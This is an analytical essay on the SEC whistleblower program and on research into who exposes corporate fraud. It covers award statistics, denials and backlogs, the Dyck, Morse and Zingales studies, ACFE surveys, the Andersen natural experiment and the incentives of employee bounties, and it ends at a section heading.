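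Even an exact ratio of awards to tips would not show a particular employee's chance of an award. One person can send many tips, and several people can share an award for one tip. A good tip may also lead to a case that ends with less than $1 million in sanctions, or help with an investigation that never becomes a case. In late 2021 the SEC was tracking more than 1,300 matters that whistleblowers' tips had opened or might help with, but it had made awards to only 214 people since the program began.

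SEC staff are more likely to investigate a tip that names the people involved, describes particular transactions or points to documents that are not public. The clerk with a list of 20 fake invoices could provide all of that, but the clerk's report counts as one tip, the same as a report from someone who only infers fraud from a fall in the share price.

In fiscal 2025, only 11% of tips fell under "Corporate Disclosures and Financials", the category closest to accounting fraud, according to the SEC Office of the Whistleblower. Market manipulation made up 28%, and fraud in selling investments, such as Ponzi schemes, made up 27%. Tipsters choose the category themselves, and the two people who filed the most tips could have shifted these percentages a lot.

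Most award recipients are insiders, including current and former employees. Insiders made up about 60% of recipients in 2021 and 62% in 2024. The rest were outsiders such as investors, competitors and market analysts. In both years, a little over half of recipients had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and the others had helped with one already under way.

### The largest awards

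The SEC paid its largest award, $279 million, to one person in fiscal 2023. That was nearly half of the year's total, and the other 67 recipients shared about $320 million. Financial Advisor's *SEC Payouts to Whistleblowers Plummet Despite Record Surge in Tips* lists "the lure of huge payouts" like this one as one of the pressures on the program.

Two cases, with awards of about $114 million each, together made up 40% of the money awarded in fiscal 2021. In the first, the whistleblower had repeatedly raised concerns inside the company before going to the SEC and another agency, and had suffered serious personal and professional hardship. In the second, one whistleblower received $110 million for analyzing public information from several sources, and another received $4 million for more limited information.

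More than half of the money in the two largest individual awards of 2021 came from related actions by other agencies. The $114 million award was $52 million for the SEC's own case and $62 million for the other agency's, and the $110 million award was split into about $40 million and $70 million in the same order. The larger part of a whistleblower's award can therefore depend on a prosecutor or regulator outside the SEC.

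In fiscal 2024, two people shared $98 million, or 38% of that year's awards. One received $82 million for the tip that started the investigations. The other, who came forward later and helped with one aspect of the cases, received $16 million.

These awards make the annual total a poor guide to what an ordinary recipient gets. The average was $5.4 million in 2024, or $3.5 million without that one case, and about $1.25 million in 2025. The typical recipient probably got much less than even these averages, since a few large awards raise them.

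The amount the SEC awards in a year also differs from the amount it pays. In fiscal 2021 it awarded $564 million and paid $466 million, leaving about $99 million to pay later. In 2025 it paid more than it awarded, and the amount it still owed fell by $105 million.

Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, estimated that as much as 25% of award money goes to lawyers and other intermediaries. At 25%, whistleblowers would keep about $1.8 billion of the full $2.4 billion.

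### Denials, delays and staff

The SEC turns down most applicants for an award. In fiscal 2025 it denied claims from 275 people and granted awards to 48, so about 15% succeeded. In 2021 it issued 318 final orders on individual claims and gave awards to 108 people, which suggests a success rate of around a third.

Some of this apparent shift to a much tougher policy probably comes from the order in which the SEC handled claims. In 2021 the Office of the Whistleblower assigned most of its lawyers to claims that were likely to succeed and only two to claims that were likely to fail. It had also just begun to use the shorter procedure for claims with a plain defect, and it issued 69 preliminary denials that way in 2021 and 198 in 2025. Denying hopeless claims faster lowers the reported success rate even if the office treats good claims as it did before.

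Some claims have no chance of success. In September 2021 the SEC barred two people who had each filed hundreds of frivolous applications. Such claims can delay payment to honest whistleblowers in the same case.

The fixed periods for applying, objecting, review and appeal add up to about seven months, not counting the time staff spend on the claim. All of this comes after an investigation and perhaps a trial. The SEC gives no average wait in its reports for 2021, 2024 or 2025. It attributes long delays to complex investigations, competing claims and the need for information from other agencies about related actions. People who object to a proposed denial can wait especially long, because the office gives priority to first decisions on other claims.

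The office that assesses these claims is small. In 2021 it had 13 full-time lawyers and three on temporary loan. By September 2024 it had 18, plus a chief, three supervisors and a few support staff. It received 396 applications that year, while the SEC issued 163 final orders. Because one order can cover several claimants, the backlog may have grown by less than the difference of 233.

The office seems to have kept pace better in 2025, at least with first decisions. It recommended 82 awards and 114 denials and issued the 198 shorter denials, a total of 394, almost exactly the number of applications it received the year before.

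A different group, the Office of Market Intelligence, sorts the tips. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received 45,130 tips, including those from people who did not want to take part in the whistleblower program. Platt had to file a freedom of information request to get even partial staffing figures for that office.

### Sanctions and repayments credited to tips

Cases that used information from successful whistleblowers had led to $6.3 billion in sanctions by the end of fiscal 2022, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *SEC Annual Whistleblower and Enforcement Reports Signal Continued Aggressiveness*. About $4 billion of this was disgorgement, and the SEC planned to return $1.5 billion to investors. A year earlier, the SEC had reported nearly $5 billion in sanctions, with more than $1.3 billion returned or due to be returned. The SEC's reports for 2024 and 2025 do not update these figures.

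By then the SEC had also awarded whistleblowers more than $1.3 billion, so whistleblowers stood to receive almost as much as the victims in these cases. The awards did not come out of the victims' money, though, and the repayments don't include any losses that investors avoided because a tip stopped a fraud early. In one fiscal 2025 case, a whistleblower received about $2 million for alerting SEC staff to an investment fraud that may still have been going on.

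The $6.3 billion is the amount that wrongdoers were ordered to pay, some of which the SEC never collects. The SEC also credits the whole case to the program even if the whistleblower only helped with an investigation that was already open, as 44% of award recipients did in 2021. Some of those cases would have succeeded anyway, so the total doesn't measure what the tips added. Measuring that would require comparing these cases with similar ones that had no whistleblower.

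### Why did awards fall?

The number of award recipients fell from 103 in 2022 to 68 in 2023 and 47 in 2024. In 2025 it hardly changed, but the total dollar amount awarded fell by three quarters, so the two drops probably have different causes.

One explanation for the fall in recipients is that the SEC could not keep up with the claims. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023) reported the fall in a year when tips rose by 50%. The fuller version in Financial Advisor, based on SEC decisions, court cases and interviews with lawyers, described a program "straining under the weight of its success". The low number of final orders in 2024 fits this explanation. The fall began well before the change of administration in January 2025, so the new leadership's priorities cannot have caused it.

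Several law firms and advocacy groups have offered explanations for the second drop. They follow the program closely, but many represent whistleblowers and earn a share of awards, so they have reasons both to criticize low payments and to reassure future clients.

Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) linked a slowdown in enforcement that year to a 17% cut in SEC staff and to changed priorities. This may have delayed some awards, but the SEC gave awards to one more person than in 2024, and the whistleblower office made more first decisions than the 354 in the record year of 2021. The total dollars awarded fell mainly because the awards were smaller, and the $98 million that two people shared in 2024 accounts for half of the fall.

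Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a partner at a firm that represents whistleblowers, was more hopeful. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), he saw "reason for cautious optimism". The office made 82 preliminary recommendations for awards in 2025, and many had probably not yet become final, which supported his view. The following year, the number of recipients rose by a third and the amount awarded more than doubled.

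The recovery was uneven. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC had rejected all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025. By early August 2026, it had made awards to 25 people, according to Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026). If both that count and the final total of 65 are right, the SEC granted about 40 awards in the last two months of the fiscal year, so one bad quarter is a poor guide to the full year.

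Wang's headline claim that the average award was at a historic low also contradicts her own figures, unless she calculated the average differently. She reported $88 million for the 25 people, an average of $3.5 million, which is nearly three times the average in 2025.

Smoak still saw signs in the 2026 figures that the SEC was becoming "more stingy". The percentages it awards would be the best evidence, but the SEC removes them from its published award orders. In fiscal 2024, it applied the presumption of a full 30% in about 90% of cases where the maximum award was $5 million or less, almost the same as in 2021. It did not give a figure for 2025. The SEC may have become stingier, but a backlog and the lack of very large awards are enough to explain most of the decline.

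A fall in SEC cases is a bigger threat to future awards. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions in fiscal 2023 and ordered nearly $5 billion in payments, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). In fiscal 2026 it brought 348, 22% fewer than the year before (Law360, *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*). It ordered $1.095 billion that year, including $343 million in penalties and $752 million in disgorgement and interest (EconoTimes, *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief*, 2026).

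Awards come years after tips, so most of this decline has yet to affect them, but it limits how large they can be. If whistleblowers had contributed to every 2026 case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards would total at most about $330 million, plus any for related actions. The same calculation for 2023 gives almost $1.5 billion.

The SEC's leaders reject case counts and dollar amounts as measures of success, and they regard 2026 as a starting point rather than a new normal, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Their view is reasonable as far as the public interest goes, since an agency can raise its numbers with many minor cases. The SEC also reported distributing $731 million to investors in fiscal 2026, more than twice the $345 million of fiscal 2024. But case counts and dollar amounts still matter to whistleblowers, because an award depends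 directly on whether the SEC brings a case and how much it collects.

### Repeat law firms and missing statistics

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argued in an earlier article, *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, that a small group of well-connected lawyers dominates the program. He drew on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. He thinks this dominance distorts the program and makes it less efficient. Some of these lawyers, like McKessy, are former SEC officials. Platt wants the SEC to disclose how often its enforcement staff have informal contact with whistleblowers' lawyers, and whether that contact affects its decisions.

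A concentration of awards among a few firms does not prove favoritism. Experienced lawyers can choose the strongest cases and know what investigators need, so their clients should win more often even if the SEC treats every tip equally. By screening out weak cases, lawyers may even help an agency that receives 27,000 tips a year. But SEC staff could come to rely on a familiar lawyer's name as a sign of quality and overlook a good tip from someone without a well-known lawyer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare tips of similar quality from different firms and from people without lawyers, but the SEC does not publish the data needed to do this.

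In *Going Dark(er)*, Platt showed that the SEC had quietly dropped six kinds of statistics from its 2022 report, all of which it had published routinely for years. It has since restored some of them, but its 2025 report omits most of them again:

| Statistic | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recipients who were insiders | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Share of insiders who first reported internally | Yes | No | No | No |
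| Share of recipients whose tips opened investigations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Where tips came from | Full list | No full list | Top five states and countries | Top five countries |
| Number of lawyers in the whistleblower office | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Number of open matters linked to tips | Yes | No | No | No |

The SEC defends its secrecy about individual awards by saying that details such as the percentage and the case name could together identify the whistleblower. This concern is serious for individual cases but much less convincing for the statistics in the table. Platt pointed out that if a company suspects an employee, it learns nothing useful from the share of all recipients who were insiders.

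He suggested several reasons for the omissions, including a lack of staff, unreliable records and a wish to hide something embarrassing, but had no evidence to decide between them. In August 2022, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda had called for the agency to consider being more open about claims and awards. Some whistleblower lawyers had also asked for more statistics, even though secrecy may give established firms an advantage over newcomers.

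The SEC's 2025 report leaves out some of the most useful figures for judging whether bounties draw employees away from their companies' own reporting systems. In 2021, more than 75% of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns internally, or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. The 2025 report gives no comparable figure and does not show how many of the year's 48 recipients were insiders.

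## Do employees catch fraud that auditors miss?

Employees expose some frauds that auditors miss, but most known frauds come to light in other ways. In the best-known study of large US companies, employees were the first to expose 26 of the 152 frauds that the companies had not disclosed themselves, and auditors exposed 16. The gap is much wider in the Senate Banking Committee's 2010 figures, in which tips uncovered about 13 times as many frauds as external auditors did.

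### Who exposed the frauds of 1996–2004?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each major fraud at a large US company between 1996 and 2004. The three finance professors started from lawsuits. When a share price drops sharply, law firms almost automatically file a securities class action, which is a suit on behalf of all the affected investors, so a serious fraud is unlikely to come out without one. But many of these suits have no fraud behind them. In the September 2009 manuscript of the article, Dyck and colleagues describe how they narrowed the list:

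1. They began with 2,171 suits from 1996–2004, after a 1995 law had made weak suits harder to bring.
2. They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501.
3. They dropped suits that judges dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits about wrongdoing by someone other than the company's managers, such as a bank selling its shares. That left 230.
4. They removed 14 cases in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made the optimistic statement that investors later sued over.

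The remaining 216 are alleged frauds. Almost all the companies settled without admitting anything, so the sample may include gross negligence or even mistakes as well as deliberate deception.

For each case, the researchers searched a news database and read about 800 articles to find who had set off the chain of events that exposed the fraud. A law student and at least one of the researchers classified each case independently, and the researchers reviewed every case again a year later. They credited journalists only if the story gave no other source, named or unnamed. Share prices offered a check on these judgments. On average, a company's shares fell 20% relative to the market in the two days around the article the researchers had picked out.

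Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reasons to hide their part in exposing a fraud. The study therefore credited a short seller whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before news of the fraud broke. It had no similar way to detect an employee who secretly tipped off a journalist, so it may have undercounted employees.

The shares below leave out the 64 frauds that the company's own management or board revealed.

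| Who exposed the fraud | 2007 working paper | 2009 manuscript | Cases (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 17.1% | 26 |
| Short sellers and shareholders | 9% | 17.8% | 27 |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 13.8% | 21 |
| Media | 14% | 13.2% | 20 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 16% | 13.2% | 20 |
| Auditors | 14% | 10.5% | 16 |
| SEC | 6% | 6.6% | 10 |
| Clients and competitors | – | 4.6% | 7 |
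| Law firms | under 2% | 3.3% | 5 |

People often quote the figures from Dyck and colleagues' 2007 working paper, which covered 230 cases, 14 more than the later version. The percentages differ between the versions partly because of how short sellers were treated. In the 2009 manuscript, a test for hidden short selling moved 17 cases into the short-seller category. Ten of these had first been credited to the company itself, and adding them raised the table's total from 142 to 152. Employees still had 26 cases and auditors 16, but the larger total reduced employees' share from 18.3% to 17.1% and auditors' from 11.3% to 10.5%. The rest of the auditors' decline, from 14% in the working paper to 11.3%, must come from the smaller sample and changes in how cases were classified.

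Neither version supports the idea that employees are the main way frauds come to light. Employees exposed 12% of all 216 cases. When frauds with larger fines and settlements were given more weight, employees' share of the 152 cases stayed at 17%, auditors' share fell to 7%, and the media's rose to 24%.

### Access to information

Dyck and colleagues attribute these results partly to what people learn through their ordinary work. The clerk who typed the 20 fake invoices learned about the fraud just by doing the job, while a short seller would have to piece it together from public reports. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people.

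The authors tested this explanation with a statistical model in which any of ten types of people or organisations could have exposed each of the 152 frauds. They classed employees and auditors as having inside access, because most of the information those two groups used came from inside the company. Lacking inside access made a group about 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud. The effect was no longer statistically clear when they gave more weight to the biggest frauds. They concluded that the difficulty of finding information matters less when more is at stake.

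This doesn't explain why employees exposed more frauds than auditors, since the model assumes they have equal access. In practice, an employee who works on the transactions probably knows more than an auditor who samples them, but the paper does not measure that difference.

Incentives are another possible explanation. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterward. By comparison, auditors lost the client at about 15% of all companies whose frauds were exposed by someone other than management or the board, and at 5% of large companies in general. The auditors who exposed frauds did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss. An auditor who suspects fraud therefore has a commercial reason to keep quiet or resolve the matter privately.

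But employees had strong reasons to keep quiet too. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported losing the job, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. By contrast, none of the 17 journalists whose careers were tracked had moved to a lesser job a year later, compared with 12% of similar journalists at the same publications. Money may have helped some employees accept the risk, since they exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where qui tam suits were available.

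### After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Auditors exposed a much larger share of frauds after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. In the earlier part of the sample, auditors exposed 7 of 114 frauds (6%) and employees exposed 21 (18%). In the later part, which covers only a short period, auditors exposed 9 of 38 (24%) and employees exposed 5 (13%).

The study could not separate the effects of several changes that happened at about the same time. Sarbanes-Oxley put independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring and firing the auditor. It also required auditors to evaluate companies' internal controls. A new professional standard approved in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the accounting scandals had shown audit firms what could happen to them if they missed it.

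The paper found no sign that the Act's protections for whistleblowers brought more employees forward. It suggested that keeping a job is a small reward if colleagues shun the person who reported, and is worth nothing if the company goes bankrupt. That explanation seems reasonable, but the later period had only five employee cases, so the apparent fall from 18% to 13% could easily be chance. The rise for auditors is too large to dismiss as easily, although it also rests on few cases.

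### Is it fair to compare employees with auditors?

Employees who expose fraud hold very different jobs. Dyck and colleagues describe 27 employee cases in detail, one more than in their final count. In at least eight, the people who came forward worked in finance or accounting, including a corporate controller, an assistant treasurer, a chief financial officer and the chief financial officer of a division. In another case, a newly appointed chief executive forced the company to reveal its problems and left within months. Few of these employees held jobs like a clerk's, and some had a better view of the accounts than any external auditor.

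Two famous cases show how much depends on the way researchers classify people:

- **Enron.** Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the company's chairman about its accounting in August 2001, and the press later called her the Enron whistleblower. Dyck and colleagues instead credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved Enron's accounts, and its staff destroyed Enron documents as the scandal broke.
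- **WorldCom.** In 2002 the company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that managers had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as long-term investments. Arthur Andersen had audited WorldCom too and had missed it. WorldCom is not on the list of 27 employee cases, probably because the company announced the fraud itself.

Cooper was both an employee and an auditor. Her discovery is evidence that people inside a company can find fraud that an external auditor misses. But she was doing the job the company paid her to do, so her discovery is only weak evidence about whether a bounty would lead someone in another department to come forward.

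The sample also includes misconduct that auditors were unlikely to find. In one case, investors accused the pharmacy chain CVS of failing to disclose that a national shortage of pharmacists was holding back its expansion. An audit of past financial statements would not normally reveal this. Limiting the comparison to frauds that involved false accounts gives a fairer test of auditors. Dyck and colleagues report that 62% of the employee cases and 88% of the auditor cases involved a restatement (a correction of published accounts) or something similar. That is about 16 employee cases and 14 auditor cases, so the employees' lead almost disappears.

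Employees also far outnumber auditors. A company with 10,000 employees might have 30 external auditors. If each group exposed one fraud at such a company, the average auditor would have been over 300 times as likely as the average employee to expose one. This difference matters for judging how good auditors are at their work, but it matters less for a bounty, which only needs to persuade one person who knows about a fraud to report it.

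Employees may not be faster either. In the 2007 paper, the typical fraud had lasted 20.9 months when an employee exposed it and 14.7 months when an auditor did. In the 2009 manuscript, the figures were about 17 months for employees and 20 for auditors. Because the order reversed between drafts, these figures can't establish which group is faster.

The biggest problem is that the data contain only frauds that became public. Suppose an auditor finds the 20 fake invoices before the company publishes its accounts and insists that it remove them. Investors never see false figures, the share price doesn't crash and nobody sues, so the case never enters the sample. The same happens if the clerk complains to an honest manager who stops the scheme in its first week. The data also omit managers who decided against fraud because they expected an audit. Auditors examine every large public company every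 year, so these omissions probably hide more of the auditors' work than the employees'.

Even so, in the 26 employee cases, employees exposed fraud that the companies' auditors had either missed or not revealed. Employees therefore add something to auditing, but the study cannot show how much they add compared with what auditors prevent.

### The fraud examiners' survey

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose 2008 survey supplied the Senate's figures, still publishes a survey every two years. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips uncovered 43% of frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit only 2%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly 24% of the frauds. Most of the other tips came from customers, vendors and anonymous sources.

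External auditors examined the financial statements of 83% of the victim organisations, but these audits are not designed to find most of the frauds in the survey. The survey covers fraud by people against the organisation they work for, and 90% of cases involved theft or misuse of its assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which is too small to matter to investors in a large company, so its external auditor would not be looking for it. The frauds that external auditors did find tended to be bigger, with a median loss of $334,000 in ACFE's detailed breakdown, compared with $138,000 for those found through tips.

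| | Dyck and colleagues | ACFE |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 216 alleged frauds, 1996–2004 | 2,402 frauds investigated from January 2024 to September 2025 |
| Organisations | Large US public companies | Organisations of all types in 143 countries and territories; about a quarter were public companies |
| Usual victim | Investors | The employer |
| Who supplied the cases | Court and news records | Fraud examiners, each describing their largest recent case |
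| Who "detected" the fraud | Whoever first brought it to public attention | Whoever or whatever first alerted the organisation |

The way ACFE collects its cases also affects the results. It surveys certified fraud examiners, 22% of whom were internal auditors and only 2% external auditors. If an external auditor finds a fraud and the client deals with it without hiring a fraud examiner, the survey is unlikely to include it. ACFE also asks only about completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it, which excludes unsolved frauds.

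Most of these tips probably had little in common with a tip to the SEC. Of the people who reported directly to someone instead of using a hotline or other formal channel, 32% told their own supervisor, the most common choice. An employer will treat a stolen laptop or a padded expense claim as a problem to fix, but a manager who is falsifying the accounts will respond very differently to a report about it. The survey is good evidence that organisations learn about theft from their staff, but much weaker evidence that they learn about fraud by the people in charge this way.

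ACFE's data don't fully support some of its conclusions. ACFE calculates that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that uncovered a fraud, because 71% of the employees who sent such tips had been trained. But 67% of the organisations surveyed trained their employees, so trained employees would have sent about two thirds of these tips even if training made no difference.

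ACFE also lists 18 anti-fraud measures, from surprise audits to hotlines, and finds that each was associated with lower losses. The median loss was 33% lower at organisations with external audits. Rewards for whistleblowers had the weakest association, at 7%, although frauds lasted 8 months at organisations that offered them and 12 months at those that didn't. Since every measure looks beneficial, ACFE is probably partly comparing well-run organisations with badly run ones. Only 14% of the organisations offered rewards, and ACFE doesn't separate the effect of rewards from that of other measures.

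### How much fraud does nobody catch?

Both data sets include only detected frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the sudden collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US accounting firms, to estimate the amount of undetected fraud.

Enron acknowledged an SEC inquiry on October 22, 2001, and by the end of November Andersen's reputation was in ruins. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for anything Andersen might have missed. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors were also suspicious. Researchers could therefore compare these companies with others that were under something closer to normal scrutiny, much as in an experiment.

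The study covered only frauds that began before November 30, 2001, and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Managers could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse, so it could not have affected their decision to start these frauds.

The calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that fraud was equally common at Andersen's clients and at other companies before the collapse. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Call the share of companies committing fraud *f*, and the share of frauds that people normally detect *d*. Then:

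- at other companies, the share caught is *f × d*;
- at former Andersen clients, the share caught is *f × 1*, or just *f*.

Dividing the first by the second cancels out *f*, which nobody can observe, and leaves *d*:

**detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught**

The paper does this for four kinds of misconduct. The counts for each group in the table are calculated from the paper's published totals and ratios.

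| Misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught (of 353) | Other companies caught (of 2,404) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud class actions | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

For example, 14.4% of former Andersen clients had to restate their accounts, compared with 4.9% of other companies, and 4.9 divided by 14.4 is 0.34. The paper's best estimate combines the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. The resulting detection rate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two out of three frauds go undetected.

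### From the detection rate to the cost

The authors then estimated how common fraud is and what it costs investors:

1. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light.
2. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives about 10% of companies committing fraud in a given year, detected or not. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 14%.
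3. Earlier research put the cost of a detected fraud at 25% of the company's share value, and of an undetected one at 10.9%. With one third detected and two thirds undetected, the average is 15.6%.
4. If 10% of companies lose 15.6%, the annual cost is about 1.6% of the value of all US public companies. That was $254 billion in 2004 and would have been $830 billion in 2021.

These figures are large enough to justify fairly expensive measures against fraud. By the paper's estimate, reducing the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% in 2004 would have saved investors about $25 billion a year. Complying with the whole Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies an estimated $19.9 billion.

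### How reliable is the Andersen estimate?

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" calls its detection rate an upper limit, because some frauds at former Andersen clients surely stayed hidden. About a quarter of those clients, for instance, kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, the true detection rate would be 0.27 instead of 0.33.

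But this reasoning holds only if Andersen's clients committed as much fraud as other companies. If they committed 50% more, the true detection rate would be 0.50.

A check of this assumption, using eight measures from 1998 to 2000, found no statistically significant sign of extra fraud among Andersen's clients. Four of the measures are weak evidence because they count only detected misconduct. If Andersen was a lenient auditor, its clients could have committed more fraud than other companies without more of it being detected. The other four measures, which use warning signs in companies' accounts such as unusual growth in unpaid customer bills, are more convincing. On these, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies and sometimes slightly better.

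Restatements are the least reassuring of the eight comparisons. Before the collapse, 16.4% of Andersen's clients had misstated accounts that they later corrected, compared with 13.7% of other companies. The difference could be due to chance, but if it was real, the detection rate based on restatements would rise from 0.34 to 0.40. Other researchers had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, than among clients of its large rivals in Houston, but leaving out companies in Texas hardly changed the result.

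Two further checks support the estimate. Among smaller companies, the detection rate for restatements was 0.42, based on 394 cases. Andersen's former clients were no longer significantly more likely than other companies to be caught in 2004–2006, when the special attention to them had presumably faded. But the class-action result for those years was imprecise, so a modest difference could have remained.

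The 10% figure is less certain than the finding that much fraud goes undetected. It combines the frequency of class-action frauds with a detection rate from other kinds of misconduct. Using the detection rate for class actions, 0.47, would have lowered the estimate to 7% and the annual cost from 1.6% of share value to about 1.3%. In their 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate lower, at one quarter, and the share of large companies committing fraud at one in seven.

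The estimated cost of undetected fraud is probably the weakest number. It is based on the poor share performance of companies whose accounts looked suspicious, and some of those companies may have been honest but badly run. On the other hand, it excludes losses to employees, lenders, suppliers and competitors.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that employees would have exposed the missing frauds. The extra cases at Andersen's former clients came to light after new auditors and other outsiders looked more closely, so the experiment supports stricter auditing at least as much as it supports paying whistleblowers. But Dyck and colleagues also think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If they are right, most of the hidden frauds were known to employees who could have exposed them but either kept quiet or told someone who did nothing.

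## Does the prospect of money bring employees forward?

Money brings some employees forward, but the measured effect is modest. The best field evidence comes from the False Claims Act, where whistleblowers filed about 7% more suits after court rulings that increased the rewards. Employees also report more when losing a job would hurt them less. The SEC's program is harder to study because it started across the whole country at once and the SEC keeps individual tips secret.

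### The employee's decision

An employee who knows about a fraud and weighs the consequences will report it if:

**(chance of a sanction × award share × amount collected × discount for delay) + moral satisfaction > expected losses**

- **Chance of a sanction** is the employee's own estimate of how likely it is that the report leads to a case that pays an award.
- **Award share** is the percentage that the whistleblower receives, from 10% to 30% under the SEC program.
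- **Amount collected** is what wrongdoers actually pay, which may be much less than what a court orders.
- **Discount for delay** reflects the fact that money in the future is worth less than money now. At 5% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth about 78 cents today.
- **Moral satisfaction** is what it is worth to the employee, in dollars, to have exposed the fraud. It can be negative for someone who would feel like a traitor.
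- **Expected losses** are lost pay, a damaged career and lost friendships, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the clerk who typed the 20 fake invoices earns $50,000 a year. She thinks she has a 40% chance of losing a year's pay, which is an expected loss of $20,000. She also expects to lose $30,000 through lower pay in later jobs, and she puts a value of $10,000 on the friendships she would risk. Her expected losses total $60,000, so without a bounty she reports only if the moral satisfaction of reporting is worth more than that to her.

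The employee could also receive the $1.2 million award from the earlier example, in which the SEC collected $4 million. If paid after five years, the award would be worth about $940,000 today, but she has to multiply that amount by her chance of getting it.

| Situation | Award if she succeeds | Chance | Value today | Moral satisfaction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | – | – | $0 | $60,000 |
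| Average tip | $1.2 million | 1 in 190 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Good tip, small case | $330,000 | 1 in 20 | $13,000 | $47,000 |
| Good tip | $1.2 million | 1 in 20 | $47,000 | $13,000 |
| Excellent tip | $1.2 million | 1 in 5 | $188,000 | None |

The 1 in 190 chance is the rough ratio of awards to tips for tips sent in 2021, and the other chances are invented. At those odds, the bounty changes the clerk's decision only if her moral satisfaction is worth between $55,000 and $60,000. People below that range stay silent even with the bounty, and people above it would report without one. At 1 in 20, the range widens to between $13,000 and $60,000.

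The calculation overstates the bounty's appeal because it treats a 1 in 20 chance of $940,000 as equal to $47,000 in cash. A clerk with rent to pay would probably value that chance at less, because they would likely suffer losses soon after reporting and then have a long wait for an award they were unlikely to get.

It also leaves out the risk of keeping quiet, which matters to anyone who took part in the fraud. Dyck and colleagues judged that avoiding legal liability was a possible motive in 35% of the cases in which they knew the employee's name. One of these employees was Weston Smith, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, who still received a 27-month sentence and had to pay $6.9 million.

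### Healthcare and the qui tam comparison

If bounties work, employees should expose a larger share of frauds in industries where they are more likely to collect a bounty. Between 1996 and 2004 there was no general bounty for accounting fraud, but an employee whose company had also cheated the government could seek one through a qui tam suit. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from government programs, so Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare frauds with those in all other industries. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 others (14%). A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005).

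The researchers tested three other explanations:

- **Bounties might attract weak accusations.** But the share of suits that judges dismissed, or that settled for under $3 million, was lower in healthcare. The paper prints 36.7%, although its own counts give 13 of 30, or 43%. The figure for other industries was about 58%.
- **Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing.** But employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to expose fraud.
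- **Healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do.** Employees did expose more frauds in flatter industries, but the healthcare effect remained after the researchers allowed for this.

Seventeen cases is still a small number. The paper's list of employee whistleblowers shows qui tam suits at four healthcare companies: Apria, Columbia/HCA, Olsten and Quorum. One executive, Donald McLendon, was the whistleblower at two of them. The bounty can't explain the other two healthcare cases on the list, HealthSouth and PhyCor. At HealthSouth, Smith seems to have wanted to limit his own liability, and at PhyCor, a physician-management company, doctors wanted better working conditions. If the four qui tam cases had come to light in some other way, the employees' share in healthcare would have been 3 of 17, or 18%, close to the 14% elsewhere,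 so most of the gap depends on those four suits.

Qui tam awards were large enough to matter. The paper lists awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, paid after waits of 5 to 10 years. McLendon received the first two. Outside qui tam, an employee had almost no lawful way to get paid. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, bet against the company's shares until he realized that this was insider trading. He then took his information to a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government, but got only a small consulting contract from the lawyer. He couldn't find another job and had to leave his hometown.

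### Do larger rewards bring more suits?

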